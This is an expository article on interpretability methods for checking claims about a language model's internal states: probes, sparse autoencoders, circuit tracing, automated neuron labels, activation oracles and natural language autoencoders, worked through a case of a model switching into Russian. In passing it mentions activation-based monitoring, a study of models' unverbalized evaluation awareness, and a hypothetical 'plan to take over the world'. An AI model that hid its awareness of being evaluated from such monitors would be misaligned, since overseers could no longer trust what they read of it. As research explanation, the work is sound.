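# Discovering, extracting and verifying knowledge of a model's internal properties

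## What it means to know something about a model's internals

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but they don't individually choose the billions of numbers that encode the procedure it follows. Researchers who study these numbers might conclude, for example, that a chatbot answers in Russian because it represents the user as a Russian speaker. Regulators, customers and other developers may have to act on such conclusions without having done the research themselves.

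### The parts of a network

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while processing a particular input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws the same contrast, between temporary states that belong to one computation and the more permanent weights that hold what the model has learned.

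A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), where a₀ is the input and layer l applies the function fₗ to the previous layer's activation, aₗ₋₁, to produce its own activation, aₗ. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, and later layers use what earlier layers added to it.

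People with black-box access to a model can send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the weights or activations. Most users of commercial models have only black-box access.

Some widely used explanation methods describe only how a model's output depends on its input. A saliency map marks the pixels or words to which an output is most sensitive. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input to identify which features mattered there, while SHAP divides credit for the output among the input features. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces such methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model solves a whole class of problems.

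Suppose a model answers an English prompt in Russian, and an attribution method ranks "vodka" as the most important word. The ranking identifies which part of the input mattered most, but not how the model used it. The model may have guessed the user's nationality from the word, or it may only associate the drink with the language. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, therefore do not count attribution scores as explanations in their own right. The scores can support a hypothesis about the model, but a researcher still has to state it.

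### What an internal claim has to contain

An internal claim is a statement about what a model's internal states contain or do, specific enough to be false. It has to name the version of the model, since a finding about an early training checkpoint may no longer hold at release. It also has to identify a place (a layer, a token position, a component), a property, the range of inputs over which the property is supposed to hold, and the observation that would refute the claim. Questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" leave most of these details unspecified. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, a term from statistics for the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it.

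"The model understands sarcasm" is not yet a claim about the model's internals. Here is a testable version, with invented figures. In release 2.1 of the model, the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of an English product review, contains information that distinguishes sarcastic from sincere reviews. A linear probe (a small classifier that reads the property from the activation) trained on electronics reviews labels at least 85 per cent of restaurant reviews correctly and beats a classifier that only counts words by ten percentage points. The claim is refuted if the probe misses either threshold on a new set of restaurant reviews. This version is much narrower than the original and omits the word "understands", because no measurement would settle whether it applies.

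The range of inputs a claim covers is the part that authors most easily leave out. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. In its toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. In the example, researchers find a neuron that makes the output masculine. The neuron could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and both readings fit the training data equally well, but only the first implies that the model is biased. Distinguishing them requires a sentence from outside that data, about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

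### Four strengths of claim

Early training checkpoints of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. In one transcript, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue for Russian in the prompt. This episode can support claims of four different strengths.

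The weakest claim is about the input. It says that the prompt contains a sign that the user speaks Russian, which anyone with the transcript can check by reading it. The prompt is in English, and its mention of vodka is weak evidence that the user speaks Russian.

The next claim is that the activation encodes the property, meaning that at some token before "vodka", the model's state carries the information "this user is a Russian speaker". This claim can be true even if the user does not speak Russian. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, that information is used, and the representation can be wrong. An activation also need not preserve every detail of the text that produced it, so a description that fits the text may still be false of the activation. For this reason,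 an Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, calls such descriptions "plausible" rather than "true", because "true" could suggest that they accurately describe a computation whose real content nobody knows.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues base the encoding claim on more than one transcript. They searched the NLA texts from five conversations, each with a switch into a different language. They found mentions of the eventual reply language well before the reply began and almost no mentions of other foreign languages, so it is unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random. The evidence still depends on the NLA, which the same researchers found makes false statements about the input at a substantial rate.

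"Encodes" can also mean several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people conflate under "representation": a state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, it can be in a format that later stages can read, and the system can actually use it. If carrying information is enough, any non-constant function of the input represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The signal that leaves the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder can read it off only after much further processing. Anyone who claims that a model encodes a property should therefore say what kind of decoder recovers it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a doubt about even a good match between states and property, because models with different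 architectures can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

A still stronger claim is that the model uses the property, here that the encoded guess about the user causes the Russian reply. Baker and colleagues point out that information can be relevant and easy to decode without playing a causal role. Joshi and colleagues use refusals as an example. If activations h predict whether a model will refuse a request, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could hold some other concept that drives both h and the refusal. Ruling this out requires an intervention, a deliberate change to h. A successful intervention shows that changing h changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that h is *the*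 refusal mechanism.

In the Russian case, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt and the model still answered in Russian, so the reply did not depend on that word. They did not change the activation, however. The readings also led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language. This is good support for their account of where the habit came from, but weaker support for the use claim, because such data could have taught the model both to encode a "real" native language and to switch languages, without the one causing the other.

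The strongest claim is about the model as a whole, for instance that it infers its users' native languages and answers in them. Five transcripts that all contain a language switch cannot support this claim, because they don't show how often the same encoding arises and the model still replies in English. A researcher would have to sample ordinary prompts to find out.

The distinction that underlies much of this, between truths about the input, truths about the hidden state and truths about the process, comes from Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The process is the whole forward pass, meaning one run of the model with its weights, its input and every intermediate step, and it includes anything the model plans or intends. Denamganaï gives an exact test for what an activation settles. Write P(π) for the set of statements true of a forward pass π.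 Then the activation h settles

S(h) = ⋂ { P(π′) : π′ produces h },

that is, the statements true of every forward pass that could have produced exactly this h. If a conversation with a Russian emigrant and one with an English bartender happened to yield the same activation at some token, that activation would not settle which of them was typing, although the transcript might.

The same construction works for any material a monitor reads. A monitor given both the transcript and the activations can therefore outperform one given the transcript alone only on statements that a careful reading of the transcript wouldn't settle. This makes white-box access useful for claims about encoding and use. Claims about the model as a whole are broader than even Denamganaï's process truths, which concern a single run.

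Claims of absence are the hardest to establish. One well-tested finding can show that a property is present somewhere in a model. But to show that a model does not represent where its users come from, a researcher would have to rule out every layer, every format and every kind of input. A failed linear probe rules out only one format, in the places where someone tried it. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which seem identical when someone looks at them, weighs them or picks them up, and differ only when someone brings a magnet near them.

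An explanation tool's failure to mention something is ambiguous in the same way. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose only from 83 to 86 per cent over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the chosen activation may lack the information, the evaluation may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer (the half of the NLA that writes the text). Only the first would mean that the information is missing, and then only from that activation. An honest negative result is usually limited to the claim that specific tests, at specific places in the model, would have found an effect of a given size and did not.

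### Finding a claim, checking it, and letting others check it

Discovery is the search for a property or component worth making a claim about. Extraction states what was found as a claim that can be true or false, usually a sentence. Verification tests that claim against evidence, preferably evidence that wasn't used to form it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering in similar steps (decomposition, description, validation), and when validation fails, the researcher revises the parts or the description. An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful, but an author may mean truth about content, about use or about process, so it helps to check which one is meant.

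A finding is reliable if the same procedure produces it again with other random seeds, fresh data and different analysts. It is auditable if someone who did not produce it can retrace the steps behind it and test it themselves. Neither property guarantees the other. Anthropic could repeat its analysis of the Russian transcript and get the same answer. Outsiders have the training code and NLAs for several open models, but not the weights of Opus 4.6, so they can try the method but cannot repeat the finding. If a team published the weights, data and code behind the doctor neuron, every reader could reproduce the label "doctor", but the label would still be wrong if the neuron responds to men.

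The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave an early official account of what counts as a correct explanation in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Its principle of explanation accuracy requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for an output, the system's process, or both. The report distinguishes this from decision accuracy, since a right decision can be accompanied by a false explanation of how the system reached it. The principle gives little guidance on testing explanations, and Phillips and colleagues acknowledged that researchers were still developing the metrics. They also use "process" broadly to cover design, workflow, documentation and information about data, so an explanation can describe the process accurately without mentioning the model's activations.

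Merry and colleagues call a claim about a model verifiable if there is a method for determining whether the claim accurately characterises the model's behaviour, and the intended audience accepts that method as epistemically adequate. Every explanation then pairs a hypothesis with its evidence. For example, part of a model might compute β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive. The hypothesis might be that risk is lowest at age 50, and the evidence is that the derivative is zero there and the second derivative is positive. A patient can understand the hypothesis without following the algebra, which a statistician can check.

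They work the scheme through for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk with 12 predictors that doctors in New Zealand use. Large neural networks are another matter. Merry and colleagues calculate that a toy network with 336 connections already has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sub-networks in which to look for a meaningful part. (A count of that kind shows that blind search is hopeless, and leaves open whether cleverer search is.)

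Their definition is weak because it relies on an audience, which may accept a poor test. Merry and colleagues even count readers' acceptance of the PREDICT explanation as evidence that the framework works. Lee and colleagues set three requirements that do not depend on the audience. A claim must be falsifiable, so that a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances; and predictive, so that it specifies what should happen in conditions nobody has yet examined. They consider the first two necessary but not sufficient, because both readings of the doctor neuron can meet them, and the only way to decide between the readings is to test their differing predictions about new sentences.

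By that standard the Russian episode does fairly well on prediction, since the suspicion of faulty training data came before its discovery. The four families of methods that Lee and colleagues grade do worse, and none meets all three demands. Probing gets a clear yes only for reproducibility, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features) get two maybes and a no, and attention maps fail all three. These grades are judgements from a position paper, not experimental results.

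## Finding candidate properties inside a model

During discovery, a method that can't establish a claim may still suggest one worth testing. If the claim is wrong, we lose only the time it takes to refute it. Overlooking a property is a bigger problem, because no later test will catch the omission.

Researchers can name a property in advance, such as "this user is a native Russian speaker", and look for it in the model's activations. This works well when they know what they are looking for, but it finds only the properties they name. They can also break the activations into parts first and then work out what each part represents. This can reveal properties that nobody had in mind, but there may be tens of thousands of parts to interpret.

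### Probes

To build a probe for the Russian-speaker property, researchers collect conversations in which they already know the user's native language. They run the model on each one, record the activation h at a chosen layer and token, and attach a label y, which is 1 for native Russian speakers and 0 for everyone else. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

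Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single offset, and σ turns any number into a probability. If w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), then w · h + b = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label.

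The weights w also define a direction in activation space, so a trained probe gives a candidate feature. The blog overview *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler method. In its hypothetical example, a model has three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats. The line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction.

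A probe, like the doctor neuron, can fit its training data for the wrong reason. If the Russian speakers in the sample mention Moscow more often than the others do, a probe that detects talk of Moscow will score well at identifying Russian speakers in that sample, but poorly when the conversations are about other topics.

The probe may also have learned the task itself, rather than reading out a property the model already represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called the control task. If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the researcher creates a control by flipping a coin once for each word in the vocabulary and using the result as that word's label wherever it occurs. For example, "vodka" might always be 1 and "table" always 0. The researcher then trains a second probe of the same design to predict these labels from the same activations. The labels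 don't depend on grammar or meaning, so this probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A hypothetical large probe that scores 97 per cent on nouns and verbs and 92 per cent on labels assigned by coin flip has a selectivity of only five points, and it may have memorised each word's label. A smaller probe that scores 94 and 60 per cent is much better evidence that the activation makes the distinction easy to read. The control doesn't solve the Moscow problem, because that pattern is really in the data and the probe doesn't need to memorise it.

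### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns its features from the activations alone, as a large dictionary of directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the encoder as

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where x is the activation, f lists the strength of each feature, and g is traditionally the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The W and b terms are learned weights and offsets. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by its direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre. In the standard version, training minimises

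‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A toy case can be worked by hand. Let the activation have two numbers, let b_pre be zero, and let the dictionary contain three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Someone has looked at the texts on which they fire and named them "Russian", "alcohol" and "vodka". The encoder has learned these rules:

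- "Russian": f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- "alcohol": f₂ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂)
- "vodka": f₃ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 9.1)

For the activation x = (3, 4), the first two rules give zero and the third gives 4.9. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), which misses the original by (0.06, 0.08). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99. The "Russian" feature at strength 3 and the "alcohol" feature at strength 4 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the loss would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. Training therefore selects the single "vodka" feature, which has the lower loss.

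Because of this preference, a feature can fail to fire on inputs that its name covers. The "Russian" feature fires at strength 3 on the activation (3, 0) but does not fire on (3, 4), although the first number is still 3. Researchers call this absorption, because a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one. The broader feature's failure to fire therefore doesn't prove that the model had no Russian-related information at that token. Arora and colleagues list absorption among the weaknesses of learned features, together with splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower features. They also point to the error that remains after reconstruction. This error was tiny in the toy case, but in a real model it can contain important information that no feature describes.

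### Circuits and attribution graphs

Probes and SAEs find properties at one place in the network, while a circuit search looks for the steps that lead to one behaviour. The researcher names the behaviour in advance but doesn't specify which parts of the network produce it.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They built a graph in which each node is one neuron at one token position. In such graphs, nodes can also be SAE features. An edge points from one node to a later one, and its weight measures the strength of the causal influence.

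The search needs a number to explain. Here it is m, the gap between the model's scores for the right verb and the wrong one. Switching off every node in turn would take a separate run for each, so the method estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much m changes when a node's activation v changes slightly:

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v,

where x is the original sentence and x′ the version with the other subject. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and m rises by 0.8 for each unit of activation. Its score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A neuron at 5.0 on both sentences scores zero, because it can't account for the difference between them. An edge gets its weight from the same kind of product, with the later node's activation in place of m. Pruning then keeps the nodes above a threshold and discards the rest.

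To test what remains, Arora and colleagues fix every node outside the circuit C at its average value over a dataset and run the model again. They define

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node fixed at its average. If the gap is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with every node fixed and 3.6 with only the circuit left running, the score is 0.9. They also fix the circuit itself and leave everything else running, which should bring the measure close to zero if the circuit is complete. This use of "faithfulness" is about process, and it is narrow: a circuit can score 1 while the researcher misdescribes what its neurons do. Nor does a high score guarantee anything about sentences outside the test set, which would take a proof.

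Gradients in a deep network are noisy, so the method computes them on a replacement model. The replacement model gives the same output as the original on one input, but it treats the nonlinear steps as linear. For example, it holds the attention weights (how much each position draws on every other) at the values they took on that input. The resulting graph can show that information about "parents" reached the position of the verb, but not why the model attended to "parents". A different sentence needs a new approximation and may produce a different graph.

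Many attribution graphs use a replacement model built from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP computes. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce is added to the graph as error terms that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues avoid those errors by using the model's own neurons, and they run their final tests on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, and the circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. They also found a circuit for naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. It includes neurons that map the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answers.

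Agreement is an easy case because anyone can write the matching sentence with a singular subject. Many behaviours have no obvious x′, so Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiments with zero in place of v(x′). They report that the findings held.

### Labels written by AI models

Neurons and SAE features have no names, and there are far too many for people to name them all. In automated labelling, an AI model does the work:

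1. Researchers run the model under study over a large body of text and record how strongly the feature fires at each token.
2. They give the passages with the strongest activations to a second AI model, which writes a short label for what they have in common.
3. A third model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts where the feature fires and how strongly.
4. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

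A version of the last two steps called detection needs less compute because it only requires a yes-or-no answer on whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives "this neuron activates for military related words" as a typical label. Most labels predicted their neuron's activation poorly, capturing more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent), according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes the vagueness of earlier labels to limiting each neuron to a single description written in one attempt, so its agents repeatedly check each description against the activations and revise it.

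A label can fit the strongest examples but not the rest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that fires most strongly on text about the Titanic. It fires more weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It also fires in places that seemed unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

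As an invented example, suppose a neuron's label is "text about the Titanic" and the test uses 50 passages that activate the neuron very strongly and 50 random passages that don't activate it. A judge given the label might get 99 of the 100 right. If the 50 strong passages are replaced with 50 drawn from everything that activates the neuron, and only ten of those mention the ship, the judge misses the other 40 and gets 59 right. The label and the neuron haven't changed, so a label's score means little unless we know how the test passages were chosen.

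Real labels have similar problems. In Google's small Gemma 3 270M model, *DUNE* (2026) reports a label score of 0.93 for a neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the automated label for one Qwen3-32B feature is "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". The label lists examples without stating what connects them, so a reader can't use it to predict whether the feature will respond to a new passage.

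Labels of this kind also describe what makes a neuron fire, not what it then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John.

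### How much the methods cover

A good label is of little use if the dictionary has no feature for the property that matters. One can check by comparing the best SAE feature for a known property with a probe trained on labelled examples. Summarising earlier work, Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which include probes, often outperform sparse dictionaries. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly reports that feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection, and that teams mapping the same model got different results.

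Comparing SAEs with probes is somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the probe gets labelled examples of the exact property in question, and an SAE's main attraction is finding properties that nobody has labelled. But when a probe easily detects a property that no SAE feature matches, the SAE has missed it, and a researcher who relied on the SAE alone would not know.

A dictionary of directions may be the wrong way to represent some properties. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects findings that models arrange days of the week and months of the year in loops, and years of history along smooth curves. An SAE could give Tuesday and Wednesday separate features without showing that they are neighbours on a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore uses "feature" for any representation of a human concept, whatever its shape.

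These problems have revived interest in single neurons, which can be studied without a second network or reconstruction error. The evidence on neurons is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the most important neurons in the image model AlexNet gave less complete explanations than the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Participants in a user study also found the neurons harder to interpret.

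### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

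Cammarata, who helped to popularise this view, now thinks it was mostly a mistake. He interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. He argues that a neuron takes on related functions during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then also to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

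A neuron's poles are the positive and negative sides of its range. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what counts as one job.

He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent figure, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network is the same as in 2023, so the difference comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. The earlier figure counted neurons whose automated label predicted over half the variance in their activation, rather than neurons judged to have one main meaning. In *I Can See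 Everything*, the blogger thezvi also warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His objection has some basis, since the essay recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings". Cammarata answers that the exact count matters less than why things share a neuron. That is a fair reply if the question is how networks learn, but it is less useful to an auditor who sees the "diy" neuron fire and wants to know whether the text is about home repairs or merely contains the letters "iy".

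Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five tests in use: whether the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split further. A unit can pass one test and fail another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a stricter, causal definition, on which a neuron is polysemantic if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with both. Experiments can establish whether the interventions have these effects, but someone still has to decide whether cats and cars are distinct concepts or two instances of a V shape.

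The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not confirm the 90 per cent figure. It traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" by the computation involved, rather than counting its meanings. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others in causal importance, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

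Their strongest evidence is predictive and does not depend on how one counts meanings. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description alone, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But random text is easy to tell apart from passages that make a neuron fire, as the Titanic example shows, and the simulation covers only strong activations.

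Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations with another experiment. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This is good evidence about ordinary text but much weaker evidence about the rare behaviour an auditor may be looking for, because rare behaviour has little effect on an average.

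Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the idea that neurons constantly mix unrelated concepts, but a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Nanda also worries that even accurate labels for individual neurons could miss what neurons do in combination. In the example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs to consider.

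## Turning activations into statements

A probe returns a probability, and an SAE returns a list of feature strengths. To extract knowledge, we still have to turn these numbers into a claim, and language models can now write one directly from an activation. These claims read like ordinary statements about the model, but the tool that produced a claim determines what would make it true.

Take an activation from the Russian transcript, just before the word "vodka". Three tools might produce these outputs, all of them invented:

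- A feature label: "Russian names, places and food", attached to an SAE feature that fires at that token.
- An answer to a question: "Russian", when a researcher asks for the user's native language.
- An unprompted description: "Informal message from a non-native English speaker, probably Russian. Confiding tone. The next word probably names a drink."

A feature's label is a claim about the feature, so it has to hold wherever the feature fires. An oracle's answer concerns one activation and covers only the topic of the question. A description also concerns one activation, but the tool selects the topics, so the description can include something nobody thought to ask about. It also combines several claims, some of which may be false. An oracle's "no" is a claim that something is absent, but a description that doesn't mention the user's language makes no claim about it.

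The wording of a statement doesn't always show whether it describes a single activation or a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write a feature's label from its direction alone, without any example passages. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried something similar with a verbalizer that Anthropic had trained only on activations. When they gave it the direction of an SAE feature, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label, and they say they have no idea why. The same tool can therefore describe one moment in one text or a feature that fires in thousands of texts, so a reader needs to know which vector it was given.

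### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Pan and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a much wider range of questions. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model under study on a text and save one or more activations.
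2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, and a question.
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle continues from there and writes its answer.

If h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the saved one, the third step computes

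h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards the length of v and keeps only its direction. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation outright. Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition because replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

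Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Since nobody can look up what an activation contains, the answers come from the text that produced it. In one dataset, a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a chatbot) assigns the assistant a personality, and the oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from activations taken during the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues added seven classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations it receives, a task that works with any text because it needs no labels. The full training set has about a million examples. In a comparison limited to 400,000 examples, including the prediction task improved most results.

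These answers are true of the text, but a given activation may not contain the information needed to reach them. Training rewards the expected answer anyway, so the oracle may learn to give the answer that is usually true for that question. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and that, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, they answer even when their confidence is low.

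An oracle can also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this "text inversion" as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, since we could learn most of what is in such an answer from the transcript. To test whether oracles can do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have recovered some of them from elsewhere, though most of their answers were wrong.

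The wording of the question can also cause errors. "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already contains a plausible answer, and an oracle can repeat it without using any information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved evaluation scores by about 10 points either way. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which supplies a motive. In another case, about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They trained them on a single narrow question-and-answer dataset, which they think probably made both problems worse, so the 10-point figure may not apply to oracles with broader training.

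Several groups have tried to reduce the influence of wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but both versions still presuppose that the model has a belief about this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a filter that samples several answers and keeps only those with enough agreement. The filter will not catch an error that the question causes every time. The paper also cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks from one set of released oracles were too generic to check.

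A more direct solution is to write the readout before asking any questions, so that it does not depend on them, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does. But the wording problem can return when someone interprets the readout. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages and asks a language model the question about each writer in 32 phrasings.

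An oracle may answer "no" because the information is absent from the activation or because the oracle can't put it into words. The same ambiguity arises when an NLA doesn't mention something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that is present in an activation from information that the oracle can put into words. The answer can also depend on which layer the activation comes from, so the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the model under study.

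### Inside a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation in text so that another model can rebuild the activation from the description. This training needs neither a question nor a known answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of one language model. The first stays frozen and supplies activations, the second (the verbalizer) learns to describe them, and the third (the reconstructor) learns to rebuild them from the descriptions.

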